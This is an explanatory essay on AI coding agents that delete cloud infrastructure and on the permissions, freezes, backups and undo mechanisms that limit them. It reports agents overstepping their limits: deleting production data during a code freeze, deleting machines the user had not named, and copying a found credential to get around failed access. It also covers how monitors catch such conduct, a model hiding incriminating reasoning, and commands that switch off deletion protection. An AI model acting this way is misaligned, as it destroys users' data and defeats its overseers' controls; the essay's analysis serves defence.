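Suppose a company sets up a server called `test-7` to show a customer a new feature. An engineer tags it as a test machine and puts it in the test account. The customer likes the feature and connects its own booking system to the server, and the salesperson says that is fine for now. Six months later, someone tells an agent to clear out old test servers. The server's name, tag and account all mark it as a test server, which was correct when the engineer set them.

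Only evidence of use can show that they are out of date. Network traffic is weak evidence, because monitoring programs and web crawlers also produce it. A customer's login record or API key is much better, because it identifies who is using the server. The agent could also search support tickets and contracts for the server's address, or ask the salesperson. One clear sign of a customer is enough to classify the server as production, regardless of its tags. A lack of such signs doesn't prove that the server isn't production, as with the nearly idle server in the earlier example.

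How thoroughly the agent should check a server before deleting it depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose deleting a test server saves $360 a year, customers use one test server in 200, and deleting one they use costs the company $100,000 on average. The expected loss per deletion is then $100,000 ÷ 200 = $500, which is more than the saving, even though the agent would be right 199 times out of 200. If a search of the login records finds nine in ten of the servers that customers use, the expected loss from deleting each remaining server falls to about $50, and the clean-up is worth doing.

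## What the agent is permitted to change and what it was asked to change

An agent can correctly identify a server as staging and still have no right to delete it. That right depends on the agent's credential, the user's request, the organisation's current rules and the server's owner. In a small team the same person may decide all four, which makes them easy to confuse.

### Permission, instruction, rule and ownership

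A credential's permissions determine which requests the provider will accept from it. When AWS receives a request, it checks the access policies that apply to the credential and either carries out the request or returns an error.

The instruction is what the user asked for, including steps the request plainly implies. An agent asked to put a website online may create a storage bucket for the site's files even if the user never mentioned one.

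A rule is a restriction the organisation imposes, often temporarily. Examples are a code freeze, during which nobody may change the system, and a requirement that a second person approve every change to production.

The owner is the person or team that answers for a resource and can agree to changes to it.

Suppose a developer on the payments team asks an agent on Friday evening to stop the team's staging server for the weekend. The company forbids deletions at weekends. The agent could run either of these commands (with the identifiers shortened here):

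```
aws ec2 stop-instances --instance-ids i-0aa11
aws ec2 terminate-instances --instance-ids i-0bb22
```

The first command passes all four tests. It stops the payments team's server, which the developer can start again on Monday. The second command permanently deletes one of the data team's servers. If the developer's credential covers both machines, the second command passes the permission test but fails the other three, because the user asked for a different action on a different machine, the company doesn't allow deletions that evening, and the data team hasn't agreed.

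A user can't give an agent authority the user doesn't have. If a developer asks the agent to delete the data team's server, the agent can follow the instruction exactly and break no company-wide rule, but it would still be acting without the data team's agreement.

| Test | Where the answer is | What happens if the agent gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Access policies at the provider | The provider rejects the request |
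| Instruction | The conversation or a ticket | Nothing, until the user notices |
| Rule | Policy documents, calendars, announcements | Nothing, unless someone has built a check |
| Ownership | Tags, team directories, people's memories | Nothing, until the owner notices |

A request that the provider accepts may still be outside what the agent was asked to do. The two are easy to confuse because only the permission test gives the agent an immediate answer. AWS denies any request that no policy allows, but coding agents often start from the opposite assumption. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models, attributes misbehaviour in coding partly to "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". If an agent like this has a broad credential, only written prohibitions restrain it.

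### The interruption of AWS Cost Explorer

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, stopped working in one region. The Financial Times and Amazon gave different explanations.

The newspaper's account is based on four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. Amazon employees told the newspaper about a second incident involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer.

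Amazon attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the fault was in a role, a set of permissions that a person or program can take on, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder also reports Amazon's narrower statement that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, so it is unclear whether Amazon denies that anything happened or only that customers could have noticed it.

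The two accounts of the December event are compatible on most points. Amazon calls the interruption brief without giving its length, and it does not deny in its published reply that Kiro chose to delete the environment. It may both be true that the role allowed the deletion and that Kiro chose it.

They lead to different conclusions about state awareness. Deleting and recreating an environment is often a sensible way to repair a test system, and infrastructure as code makes it easy, but it is a poor way to repair a system that customers are using. If the Financial Times is right, Kiro either lacked the information that customers depended on the environment or gave it too little weight. Better information about what was in production would have helped in the first case but perhaps not in the second.

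The agent's knowledge matters much less in Amazon's account, because a correctly configured role would have blocked the deletion whatever the agent believed. But Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", so the people responsible for the role didn't know what it allowed. An agent can ask AWS to simulate a role's permissions before using the role. The simulation would have shown that the role could delete the environment, but not that this permission was unintended.

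Amazon's comparison with manual work is fair about permissions, but it doesn't show whether an engineer working by hand would have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

The Decoder argues that Amazon's later decision to require peer review for production access is in tension with the claim of user error. This argument is weak, since peer review is a natural remedy for user error too. But the decision does suggest that nothing had reliably enforced the requirement for a second approval.

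No public record shows which account is correct, and Amazon wrote its postmortem for internal use. The agent's session log would be the most useful evidence. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so the log should show whether an engineer approved the deletion or had switched the prompts off.

### The code freeze at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, which provides a coding agent and hosts the applications it writes. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent about it. According to his posts on X, the agent still deleted the production database's records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

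The agent had been told about the freeze, but the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The database connection accepted changes during the freeze as it had before.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data and that this should never be possible. Replit began automatically giving applications separate development and production databases. It also started work on a mode that lets the agent discuss and plan changes but not make them.

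Now that the databases are separate, permissions enforce part of the rule. An agent working in development connects to a database that no customer uses, so it can't repeat this accident unless it finds another way into production. But if a user lets the agent work on production and then announces a freeze, the separation doesn't stop the agent from making changes. The planning mode is closer to a real freeze, as long as the agent can't switch it off.

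On AWS, an administrator can write a temporary freeze directly into an access policy. This invented statement blocks the deletion of servers and databases over the Christmas holidays:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["ec2:TerminateInstances", "rds:DeleteDBInstance"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "DateGreaterThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2026-12-18T17:00:00Z"},
    "DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2027-01-04T08:00:00Z"}
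  }
}
```

A "Deny" statement overrides any policy that allows the same action, so the agent would get an error even if it had forgotten about the freeze. But this policy would not have saved Lemkin's records, because it covers requests to AWS to delete a whole database server, and a program that deletes records inside a database sends its commands straight to the database. To freeze the records as well, the administrator would have to give the agent a read-only database login.

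The administrator also has to make sure the agent can't edit the policy. People will sometimes need an exception, for example to repair an outage on Christmas Day, and someone other than the agent should be able to grant it.

### Virtual machines that the user had not named

OpenAI reports a different kind of failure from its internal use of the GPT-5.6 Sol model. A user had authorised the agent to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's summary. The agent looked for them in one namespace, a section of a system in which each name is unique, and didn't find them. It substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped programs running on them and forcibly removed their worktrees (working copies of a project's code). It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work on machine 6, and stopped after the user objected.

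The summary, from OpenAI's monitoring system, doesn't include the agent's reasoning. The agent's actions make sense only if it assumed that these were the machines the user meant, or that they were equally disposable. The user had authorised the deletion of three particular machines, and the agent apparently treated this as permission to clean up any three.

The agent had evidence against that assumption. Programs were running on the machines, which suggests that somebody was using them. The failed search also had more likely explanations. Someone might already have deleted the machines the user named, they might have been in another namespace, or the user might have mistyped the names. The empty result showed only that those machines weren't where the agent had looked, as when Terraform looks in the wrong region.

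In another case from the same card, a job on a remote machine couldn't read its files in the cloud. The user had asked the agent to keep the work running. The agent searched hidden folders on the local machine for stored credentials, copied an access token and two other files to the remote machine, and restarted the job. The user had not authorised this way of keeping the work running.

A successful request doesn't prove that an agent had permission to make it. In this case, the first credential failed, so the agent had evidence that the job lacked access. It got around this by finding a credential that worked, much as the agent at PocketOS had done. A narrow credential restricts an agent only if the agent can't get a broader one.

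OpenAI rates such behaviour severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object. Severity 4 is for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has not seen Sol take any. OpenAI attributes the problem mainly to eagerness to finish the task and an overly permissive reading of instructions. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings also contributes, and it has seen stronger effects when the operator's standing instructions emphasise persistence. Telling an infrastructure agent never to give up may therefore make this kind of failure more likely.

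After the model's release, several users reported losing data. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) relays a report from the developer Bruno Lemos that he lost a production database after Sol ran "destructive integration tests" without being asked. Integration tests, which check that parts of a system work together, often begin by clearing a database, so the agent needed to check which database it was connected to and whether the user wanted any tests.

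Some of the other losses had a simpler cause. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports OpenAI's explanation that in "a handful" of cases the model tried to redirect the `$HOME` variable to a temporary folder and accidentally deleted the user's whole home folder, which OpenAI calls "an honest mistake". Even an agent that always asked before deleting someone else's files might have made this mistake, because it would have believed it was deleting its own temporary folder.

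### What OpenAI's tests measure

OpenAI has tested its coding models for destructive behaviour since late 2025. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) explains that its coding agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made while the agents were working. Commands such as "clean the folder" could also lead an agent to delete much more than the user intended.

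To train the model out of this, OpenAI had a second model play the user and make conflicting edits during the agent's practice tasks, and rewarded the agent if it did not undo them. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The score, called destructive action avoidance, runs from 0 to 1. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same training and test for the next model.

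OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) adds a harder test, in which the agent must undo its own changes at the end of a long run while keeping the simulated user's work intact. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) repeats both tests. The table combines the results from these cards with the score for Sol. A dash means that the card's results on destructive actions do not include that score.

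| Model | Card with the score | Destructive action avoidance | Cleanup: own changes fully undone | Cleanup: user's work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | November 2025 | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | November 2025 | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | March 2026 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | March 2026 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
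| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.83 | – | – |

The often-quoted rise from 0.66 to 0.88 is therefore correct, but it isn't clear how much of it came from training. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the first model that OpenAI describes as trained against simulated user edits, scored only five points higher than GPT-5.1-Codex. The largest jump came with GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored twelve points higher than GPT-5.2-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI had by then also added instructions to its command line agent to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing, and these may account for some of the gain.

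Sol's lower score is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI tested earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious and Sol without them. OpenAI left the instructions out because it wanted Sol to work more independently. The same card gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.88 instead of the earlier 0.90, which puts Sol five points below it. The gap could reflect a change in the model, the missing instructions or both.

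OpenAI does not report how many tasks these scores are based on. With 100 tasks, a score of 0.88 would have a margin of error of about ±0.06, and most of the differences between neighbouring models could be due to chance.

A model can also score well on avoidance by doing nothing. The GPT-5.6 card therefore includes a combined score, which counts a run only if the model completes the task correctly and leaves the user's data intact. GPT-5.5 and Sol both score 0.44. Sol failed to complete the task correctly in almost half of the runs in which it left the data intact.

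The blogger Zvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, points out that with a score of 0.88, the model still fails to avoid the destructive action in 12 per cent of cases. The warning is fair, but the figure isn't an estimate of how often the model destroys data in ordinary use, because OpenAI designed the test to include edits that the model could destroy.

The cleanup test is more relevant to infrastructure, because the agent has to work out what belongs to it. Grigorev's agent had the same problem when it tried to remove the duplicates it had created and leave the course platform alone. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on avoidance but only 0.08 on preserving the user's work during a cleanup, so a good result on the first test is little evidence of a good result on the second. GPT-5.5 did much better on the cleanup test, scoring 0.57, but was still far from reliable. OpenAI found that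 on internal coding tasks, GPT-5.5 acted as though existing work was its own more often than GPT-5.4 did.

Both tests cover a user's edits and data in a coding workspace. As OpenAI describes them, they don't require the model to recognise a production database, obey a freeze that ends on Monday, or find out which team owns a server. A high score is therefore encouraging evidence that the model will preserve work that belongs to the user, but it doesn't show whether the model will follow the organisation's rules.

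### Simulated work and the newest results

OpenAI also estimates how often its agents misbehave in realistic work. It takes recorded tasks from inside the company and has a new model continue them from partway through. To keep the new model from touching real systems, another model simulates its tools' replies. A monitor then rates the severity of any misbehavior.

With this method, OpenAI found severity 3 behaviour in one in 10,000 continuations for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A company whose agents took 2,000 comparable turns a day would have such an incident every five days on average. Few of these incidents would be deletions, because the category also includes actions such as uploading private data to an unapproved service. OpenAI warns that its internal tasks differ from those of its customers.

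Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in the simulation. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size in real internal use, though OpenAI describes the absolute rate as low. The simulation is reasonably realistic. When a model was asked which of two recordings was real, it picked the simulated one 42 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, stays within its authorised scope more reliably than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra for higher-severity misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in browsing and office work, including actions that lose data or use excessive access.

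These comparisons are with Sol, which had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, so half of Sol's rate may not be much lower than GPT-5.5's. They also come from OpenAI, which sells the model. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. One reason it gave is evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

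### Training the model and limiting it from outside

Training a model to check before it acts can cover situations that no administrator foresaw. Unlike an access policy, it can also handle vague instructions. If a user says "clean up the old machines" and means the three from last week's experiment, no access policy would show that, but a well-trained agent can notice the ambiguity and ask.

But training only makes mistakes less likely, and the chance of at least one still grows with every action, as it does with NSync's repairs. That risk may be acceptable for edits to a text file but is much less acceptable for deletions in production.

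Agents can also ask too often, and developers train against this. One of OpenAI's tests treats a request for confirmation as a fault if the task is already clear and no policy requires the agent to ask. That is reasonable, because users who get too many questions stop reading them or switch them off. A model therefore has to learn when to ask, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

Explicit rules help, though apparently not completely. OpenAI trains its models, when they operate a computer, to follow a developer's policy on which actions need the user's confirmation. On the general part of its test of this behaviour, every model from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 scored between 0.91 and 0.94. That the scores hardly changed across these generations suggests that better models alone may not close the remaining gap soon. Operating a computer through its screen differs from managing servers, so the figures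 may not carry over exactly.

A limit enforced outside the model applies even when the model is mistaken. By default, OpenAI's coding agent runs in a sandbox that lets it edit files only in the current project and blocks network access. Vaughan observes that none of the reported deletions by Sol happened inside the sandbox or with approval prompts switched on. This fits how the sandbox works, but public complaints can't show how often either setup fails.

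The sandbox is also less useful for infrastructure than for files. An agent that manages cloud servers needs network access to the provider's API, so the operator has to allow the access that lets the agent do the most damage. OpenAI recommends limiting agents to trusted sites and safe types of request. Filtering by request type works with an API that uses "get" only for reading, but AWS's API for servers also accepts deletions sent as "get" requests. It is better to limit what the agent's credential permits.

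AWS lets a program request a temporary credential and attach an extra policy to it. The credential allows only what both the original role and the extra policy allow, so a policy that lists only the changes a task needs prevents the agent from using it to make any others. If the agent in OpenAI's example had been working on AWS with a credential limited to machines 1, 2 and 3, its attempt to delete machine 5 would have failed with an error.

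But someone has to determine T, which is easy when the user has listed three machines and hard when the user has asked for a general clean-up. The agent can draw up the list itself and may include the wrong machines, but the user can read the list before the agent receives the credential. The policy must also cover the method the agent will use. Permission to delete a server through AWS's API is separate from permission to log in to that server and stop its programs, which is what Sol did.

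External limits can also fail. According to Amazon, the Cost Explorer interruption began with a misconfigured limit. In OpenAI's case of the copied access token, the agent found another credential. People are also tempted to remove limits that get in the way of ordinary work, as the three developers in the first section did with their approval prompts.

Monitoring can catch some of what gets past both. In one of OpenAI's tests, Sol described its planned deletions more explicitly in its written reasoning than GPT-5.5 had, which made them easier for a monitor to detect. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so this advantage may not last. An earlier version of the monitor recognised 97.6 per cent of severity 3 cases in a set of 21 real transcripts, each classified ten times, but only 69 per cent in a set of borderline ones. A monitor also has to work quickly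 to stop an agent from deleting a database, because one that reviews transcripts afterwards can only report the deletion.

For rules that people can state in advance, such as a holiday freeze or a ban on deleting production databases, external limits are clearly better than training. The Replit agent had been told the rule, but a read-only database login would have protected the records whether or not the agent obeyed. Training matters more for instructions and ownership, where the answer often depends on what the user meant or which colleague is using a machine. Even an agent that is good at asking when it is unsure benefits from a narrow credential, because it will sometimes be confident and wrong.

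## Whether a change can be undone

An agent that has permission to make a change and has understood the request can still delete the wrong thing. The harm then depends on how much anyone can recover and how soon.

### What an undo has to restore

To undo the deletion of a database, an operator has to restore a running database server with the right settings, the data, and the identifier and network address that other programs use to find the database. How long this takes also matters, because customers usually can't use the service until it is restored.

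| Method | Resource | Data | Identifier and address | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recreate from the configuration | Yes | No | Only if the new resource can take the old name | Usually minutes |
| Restore a backup | Yes, as a new resource | Up to the moment of the backup | Only if the new resource can take the old name | Minutes to hours, depending on size |
| Cancel a soft delete | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually minutes, but only during the waiting period |

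While AWS was trying to recover the course platform's data, Grigorev created a new, empty database. A Terraform plan could then have shown "No changes", because the configuration describes the database server and not the rows in it. An agent that took this as proof of recovery would have been wrong. Once the real data was back, Grigorev had two similar databases and had to be careful to delete the right one.

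A backup can restore only the data that existed when it was made. AWS backed up the course database at 2 a.m., and the deletion happened at about 11 p.m. If AWS recovered that backup, anything students had submitted in the 21 hours between would be missing.

Restored data can also end up at a different address. Railway's point-in-time recovery rebuilds a database as it was at a chosen moment, but according to Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, it does so in a second service beside the original. The team then has to point its programs at the new service or copy the missing rows back to the original.

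### Review of the plan

Terraform shows a deletion in its plan before carrying it out, so a person can reject it. But an agent with a shell can approve the plan itself, skip the approval step, or use AWS's command line tool, which doesn't produce a plan. The review can reliably stop the agent only if something else enforces it. One way is to give the agent a read-only credential, which is enough to compute most plans, and give the credential that can apply them to a person or a separate system.

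Railway similarly collects dashboard changes in a list that the user can inspect, and applies them only when the user deploys them. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's own agent stages destructive operations this way. The agent at PocketOS called the API directly, so no such list appeared.

### Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting

An operator can mark a resource in the configuration as one that Terraform must not delete:

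```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "courses" {
  # settings of the database
  lifecycle {
    prevent_destroy = true
  }
}
```

If a plan would delete or replace this database, Terraform stops with an error. The same applies to `terraform destroy`, so these lines should have stopped the run that deleted the course platform.

The protection disappears if someone removes the whole block. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* explains that Terraform does not record this setting in the state file. Once the block is gone, the next apply therefore deletes the database. An agent tidying up a configuration could easily remove a block that looked unused.

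Renaming the resource without declaring the move also stops `prevent_destroy = true` from protecting the existing database, because the setting then applies only to the new address. Terraform would plan to delete the database at the old address, even though the setting is still in the file.

An agent that can edit the files can change `true` to `false` without needing any AWS permission. The setting also has no effect on requests that reach AWS by another route.

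HashiCorp recommends using `prevent_destroy` sparingly because it blocks some legitimate changes. Terraform also accepts only a fixed value for it, so a module (a reusable piece of configuration) must protect the database in both production and development or in neither. Users have asked for a more flexible version since 2016, and OpenTofu 1.12 now lets the value depend on a variable (InfoQ, 2026). But an agent could then presumably switch the protection off by setting the variable on the command line, without a code change that a reviewer would see.

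### Deletion protection at the provider

RDS, AWS's database service, has had its own deletion protection since 2018. According to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018), it applies in the console, at the command line and in the API. AWS rejects requests to delete a protected database whether they come from Terraform, a script or a person, regardless of what the configuration files contain.

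AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* says deletion protection is on by default for databases created in the console. An agent usually creates databases through Terraform or the command line, where someone has to turn it on.

The same page explains how to switch it off, which takes one request and causes no outage:

```
aws rds modify-db-instance --db-instance-identifier courses \
  --no-deletion-protection --apply-immediately
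```

An agent whose credential allows it to modify the database can run this command and then repeat the deletion. Grigorev, who has since enabled both AWS's protection and Terraform's, describes them as friction, which seems right. The extra step stops accidents and leaves a warning in the audit log, but it won't stop an agent that works around the error. A policy that denies the deletion is stronger, because the deletion would still fail if the agent switched the protection off. Neither measure protects the rows inside the database.

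### Soft delete and Railway's 48 hours

When a user deletes a volume in Railway's dashboard, Railway queues the deletion for 48 hours and emails a link to cancel it. Until late April 2026, a deletion through the API took effect immediately.

After antjanlaban deleted the wrong volume through the API on 13 April, a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made in the dashboard and that the API documentation described the deletion as permanent. Within two weeks, the agent at PocketOS used the same operation. Railway then added the same delay to API deletions and announced the change in *Changelog #0288*. Abdelwahab says Railway now also delays the deletion of a volume's backups.

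Railway describes no option for skipping the delay, so an agent with the account's token apparently can't switch it off. Soft delete is therefore the only protection so far that doesn't depend on the agent leaving a setting alone. But the agent can still destroy the data in other ways. In May 2026, a customer who had replaced a production volume asked for help in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026). The reply was that Railway could restore a deleted volume within 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped it instead.

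Someone also has to notice the deletion before the recovery period ends. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, the deletion becomes permanent at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most of the staff are back.

RDS has no waiting period during which a customer can cancel a deletion. AWS says its support team might be able to recover a database for up to six days after the deletion request, which fits what happened to Grigorev. An operator can ask for this after a mistake but shouldn't plan on it.

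### A deletion that seemed to have failed

In *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon), a Railway user describes a confusing result of soft delete. The user had moved a database to another region and deleted the old service, which left its volume behind. The dashboard shows each volume on its service's card, so the detached volume didn't appear there. The user deleted it from the command line, and the tool reported deleting it, but the volume was still in the list.

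The user then tried the API. It returned `true`, but the volume was still there, with its state listed as "READY". The user attached it to a new service, deleted it again, and then deleted the whole service, once from the command line and once in the dashboard. After five attempts, the user reported a bug.

Railway replied that the deletion had worked. The volume still held data, so it was in its 48-hour waiting period, and the cancellation link had gone to the user's email. meirelon accepted this and suggested a better message, "queued for deletion — retained for 48h", which would have ended the investigation at the first attempt.

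An agent could make the same mistake with worse results. Checking that a deletion happened is good practice, but here the result was misleading. The user also went from trying to delete one volume to trying to delete the services it was attached to. Grigorev's agent made a similar move from individual deletions to `terraform destroy`. If a provider reports success but still lists the resource, the agent should look for a waiting period before it tries anything stronger. Providers could help by including the final deletion date in the API response, which an agent is more likely to read than the owner's email.

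Another customer made the opposite mistake in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026). Railway's agent had proposed replacing a volume and told the user to look for a backup. The screenshots showed both changes marked "Discarded", so according to Railway they had never taken effect and the data should still have been there. If the user had believed the agent and set up a new database over the old one, the data might actually have been lost.

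### Backups that disappear with the original

Deleting an RDS database also deletes its automated backups unless the request says otherwise, according to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*. Snapshots that someone made by hand survive. AWS also takes a final snapshot by default, but the caller can decline it. These two commands delete the same database with very different consequences:

```
aws rds delete-db-instance --db-instance-identifier shop-old \
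  --skip-final-snapshot

aws rds delete-db-instance --db-instance-identifier shop-old \
  --final-db-snapshot-identifier shop-old-final \
  --no-delete-automated-backups
```

The command without a final snapshot leaves only manual snapshots and any backups the team had copied to another region. The longer command leaves a final snapshot and keeps the automated backups until they would normally expire. AWS support told Grigorev that the request in his case was clearly to delete everything.

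An agent whose credential has broad rights over RDS can usually delete even retained backups, using a single command given in AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups*.

Wiping a Railway volume deletes all of its backups, and a user can restore a backup only into the same project and environment. Railway says that disabling point-in-time recovery also deletes the storage bucket that holds its records. Railway recommends in its backup guide that users keep a dump, a file containing the whole database, somewhere else in case they lose a volume or project.

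The guide describes a copy that survives anything that happens to the project, but its instructions put the storage bucket in that same project. An account token that can delete the project could presumably delete the bucket too. Storage outside Railway, which the guide also mentions, is the better choice, as long as the agent's machine doesn't hold the password for it.

Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps its own "disaster backups" at another site in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost, even for customers who haven't configured backups. He explains that PocketOS's ordinary backups only looked unavailable, because the API had deleted their entries along with the volume's. Customers can't rely on Railway to use its disaster backups to correct their mistakes. On 3 September 2026, a customer with empty tables in a production database asked in *Volume data loss* (pernorrgren) whether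 Railway had any copy from before that day. Railway's support bot answered that the volume was healthy and that it could not restore data lost this way unless the customer had enabled backups.

A useful test of a backup is therefore whether one credential could delete both the original and the copy. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, including some in S3 with versioning, so another `terraform destroy` would not delete them. An agent with full rights over his AWS account still could, though in several more steps.

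### Testing a restore

A backup can be useless, for example because the file is incomplete or nobody has the key. The only reliable way to check a backup is to restore it, and Grigorev has automated this.

AWS makes its regular backup at 2 a.m. At about 3 a.m., a program creates a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another program counts the rows in one table to check that the database can be queried. The system then stops the database, so Grigorev pays only for its storage, and deletes the copy from the night before. He always has one recently restored copy that he could put into service.

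This shows that the backup is readable and gives a realistic recovery time. But a row count in one table doesn't show that the other tables are complete, and the query succeeds even if the count is zero. Comparing the counts for all important tables with the previous night's would detect a database that someone had emptied. The routine also deletes a database every night, so its credential should allow it to delete only the copies.

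Railway's guide describes a similar drill and advises recording how long the restore took and how old the backup was. The reader restores the backup into a scratch database on the production server, then deletes that database with `DROP DATABASE restore_drill`. A person can do this safely, but an agent running the drill would have a connection that lets it delete the production database with the same command and a different name. Restoring to a separate server would avoid this risk.

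### A plan of five actions

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, divide agents' actions into five classes according to what it would take to recover from them, and suggest an approval rule for each. Their scheme fits infrastructure fairly well. Suppose an agent has moved a web shop to a new database and proposes these steps:

| Action | What an undo requires | Class | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
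| List the databases and their open connections | Nothing | No effect | None |
| Correct the owner tag on a staging server | Writing back the old value, which the agent has recorded | Restorable | None, but the agent reports it afterwards |
| Create a second web server at $0.20 an hour | Deleting it, though the hours used stay on the bill | Compensable | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Allow administrators to log in only from the office | Restoring the old rule, if somebody can still reach the system | Hard to recover | Ask for this action |
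| Delete the old database without a final snapshot | Possibly nothing would work | Irreversible | Explicit authorisation by a person |

The login rule applies even though an agent could often reverse the change with one API request, because the agent can't do so if the change shuts it out of the machine it works through. Waghmare and Sufi put all changes to access in this class.

The agent can move the last action to a safer class by carrying it out differently. It could stop the old database for a few days to see whether anything still uses it, take a snapshot, check that the snapshot exists, and then delete the database with the longer of the two commands above. Recovery would then be possible, though it would take some time and money. Waghmare and Sufi allow this kind of reclassification only if the agent confirms the copy before it acts. If the copy fails, the original class applies again.

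Classifying the actions takes judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 ratings in a draft list of tools, he agreed with 75, and in 67 cases he judged recovery to be harder than the draft rating indicated. The disagreements were partly about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might already have seen the change.

Undoing a change can also destroy work done after it. In the pair's experiments, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed another paragraph. Restoring the whole file from the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time, while merging the versions kept it. In a database test, dropping a table that the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added, and the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. Restoring a shop's database to last night's backup would likewise remove today's orders, which is a reason to restore the backup into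 a second database and copy back only what is missing.

### Approvals that nobody reads

A good objection to approval rules is that people approve long plans without reading them. A tired engineer could easily miss one database in a plan as long as Ratier's, which had 159 entries.

Sorting actions by reversibility does not necessarily reduce the number of questions. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing general tasks. In 1,209 ordinary runs, a rule that asks before every write would have asked 1,895 times, about 1.6 times per run. Their own rule would have asked 1,904 times, and a rule limited to severe actions 1,087 times. In 29 other runs, planted instructions had led the agent into a harmful action. Their rule would have asked about that action in all 29 runs, but the limited rule would have done so in only 9. These were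 not infrastructure tasks, and nobody was answering the questions, so we can't tell from the recordings how carefully people would have read them.

The paper also contains an unintended example, in which an AI system suggested classing a tool as having no effect although it could write to a file. Sufi made most of his ratings by approving that system's suggestions in batches. The paper discloses this and does not count the review as independent.

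It helps to show the person approving a plan only its deletions and replacements, which a script can extract from the machine-readable plan. For Ratier's plan, that would be about 8 entries instead of 159. The script could also add each database's size, the time of its last write and the age of its latest tested backup. The confirmation should name the resource. AWS's console asks the user to type "delete me", which is the same for every database and so doesn't show that the user has checked which one they are deleting. Some approvals will still be careless, and then soft delete and separate backups matter more than the approval.

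### Undo for operations agents

There is still little research on undo for agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works included some form of rollback, and that even fewer included methods for undoing effects outside the agent.

The most developed example for cloud operations is *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a system that repairs faults in services running on Kubernetes. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it and try to fix it, and only one agent at a time may change anything. Before each attempt, STRATUS records the current state. It then runs at most 20 commands and measures how severe the problem is:

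μ = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

Here A is the set of active alerts, V the set of broken promises about service quality and L the set of unhealthy machines, and the weights w are positive. If μ is no higher after the changes than before, STRATUS keeps them. Otherwise an undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest. In an example from the paper, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

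STRATUS also rejects actions it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

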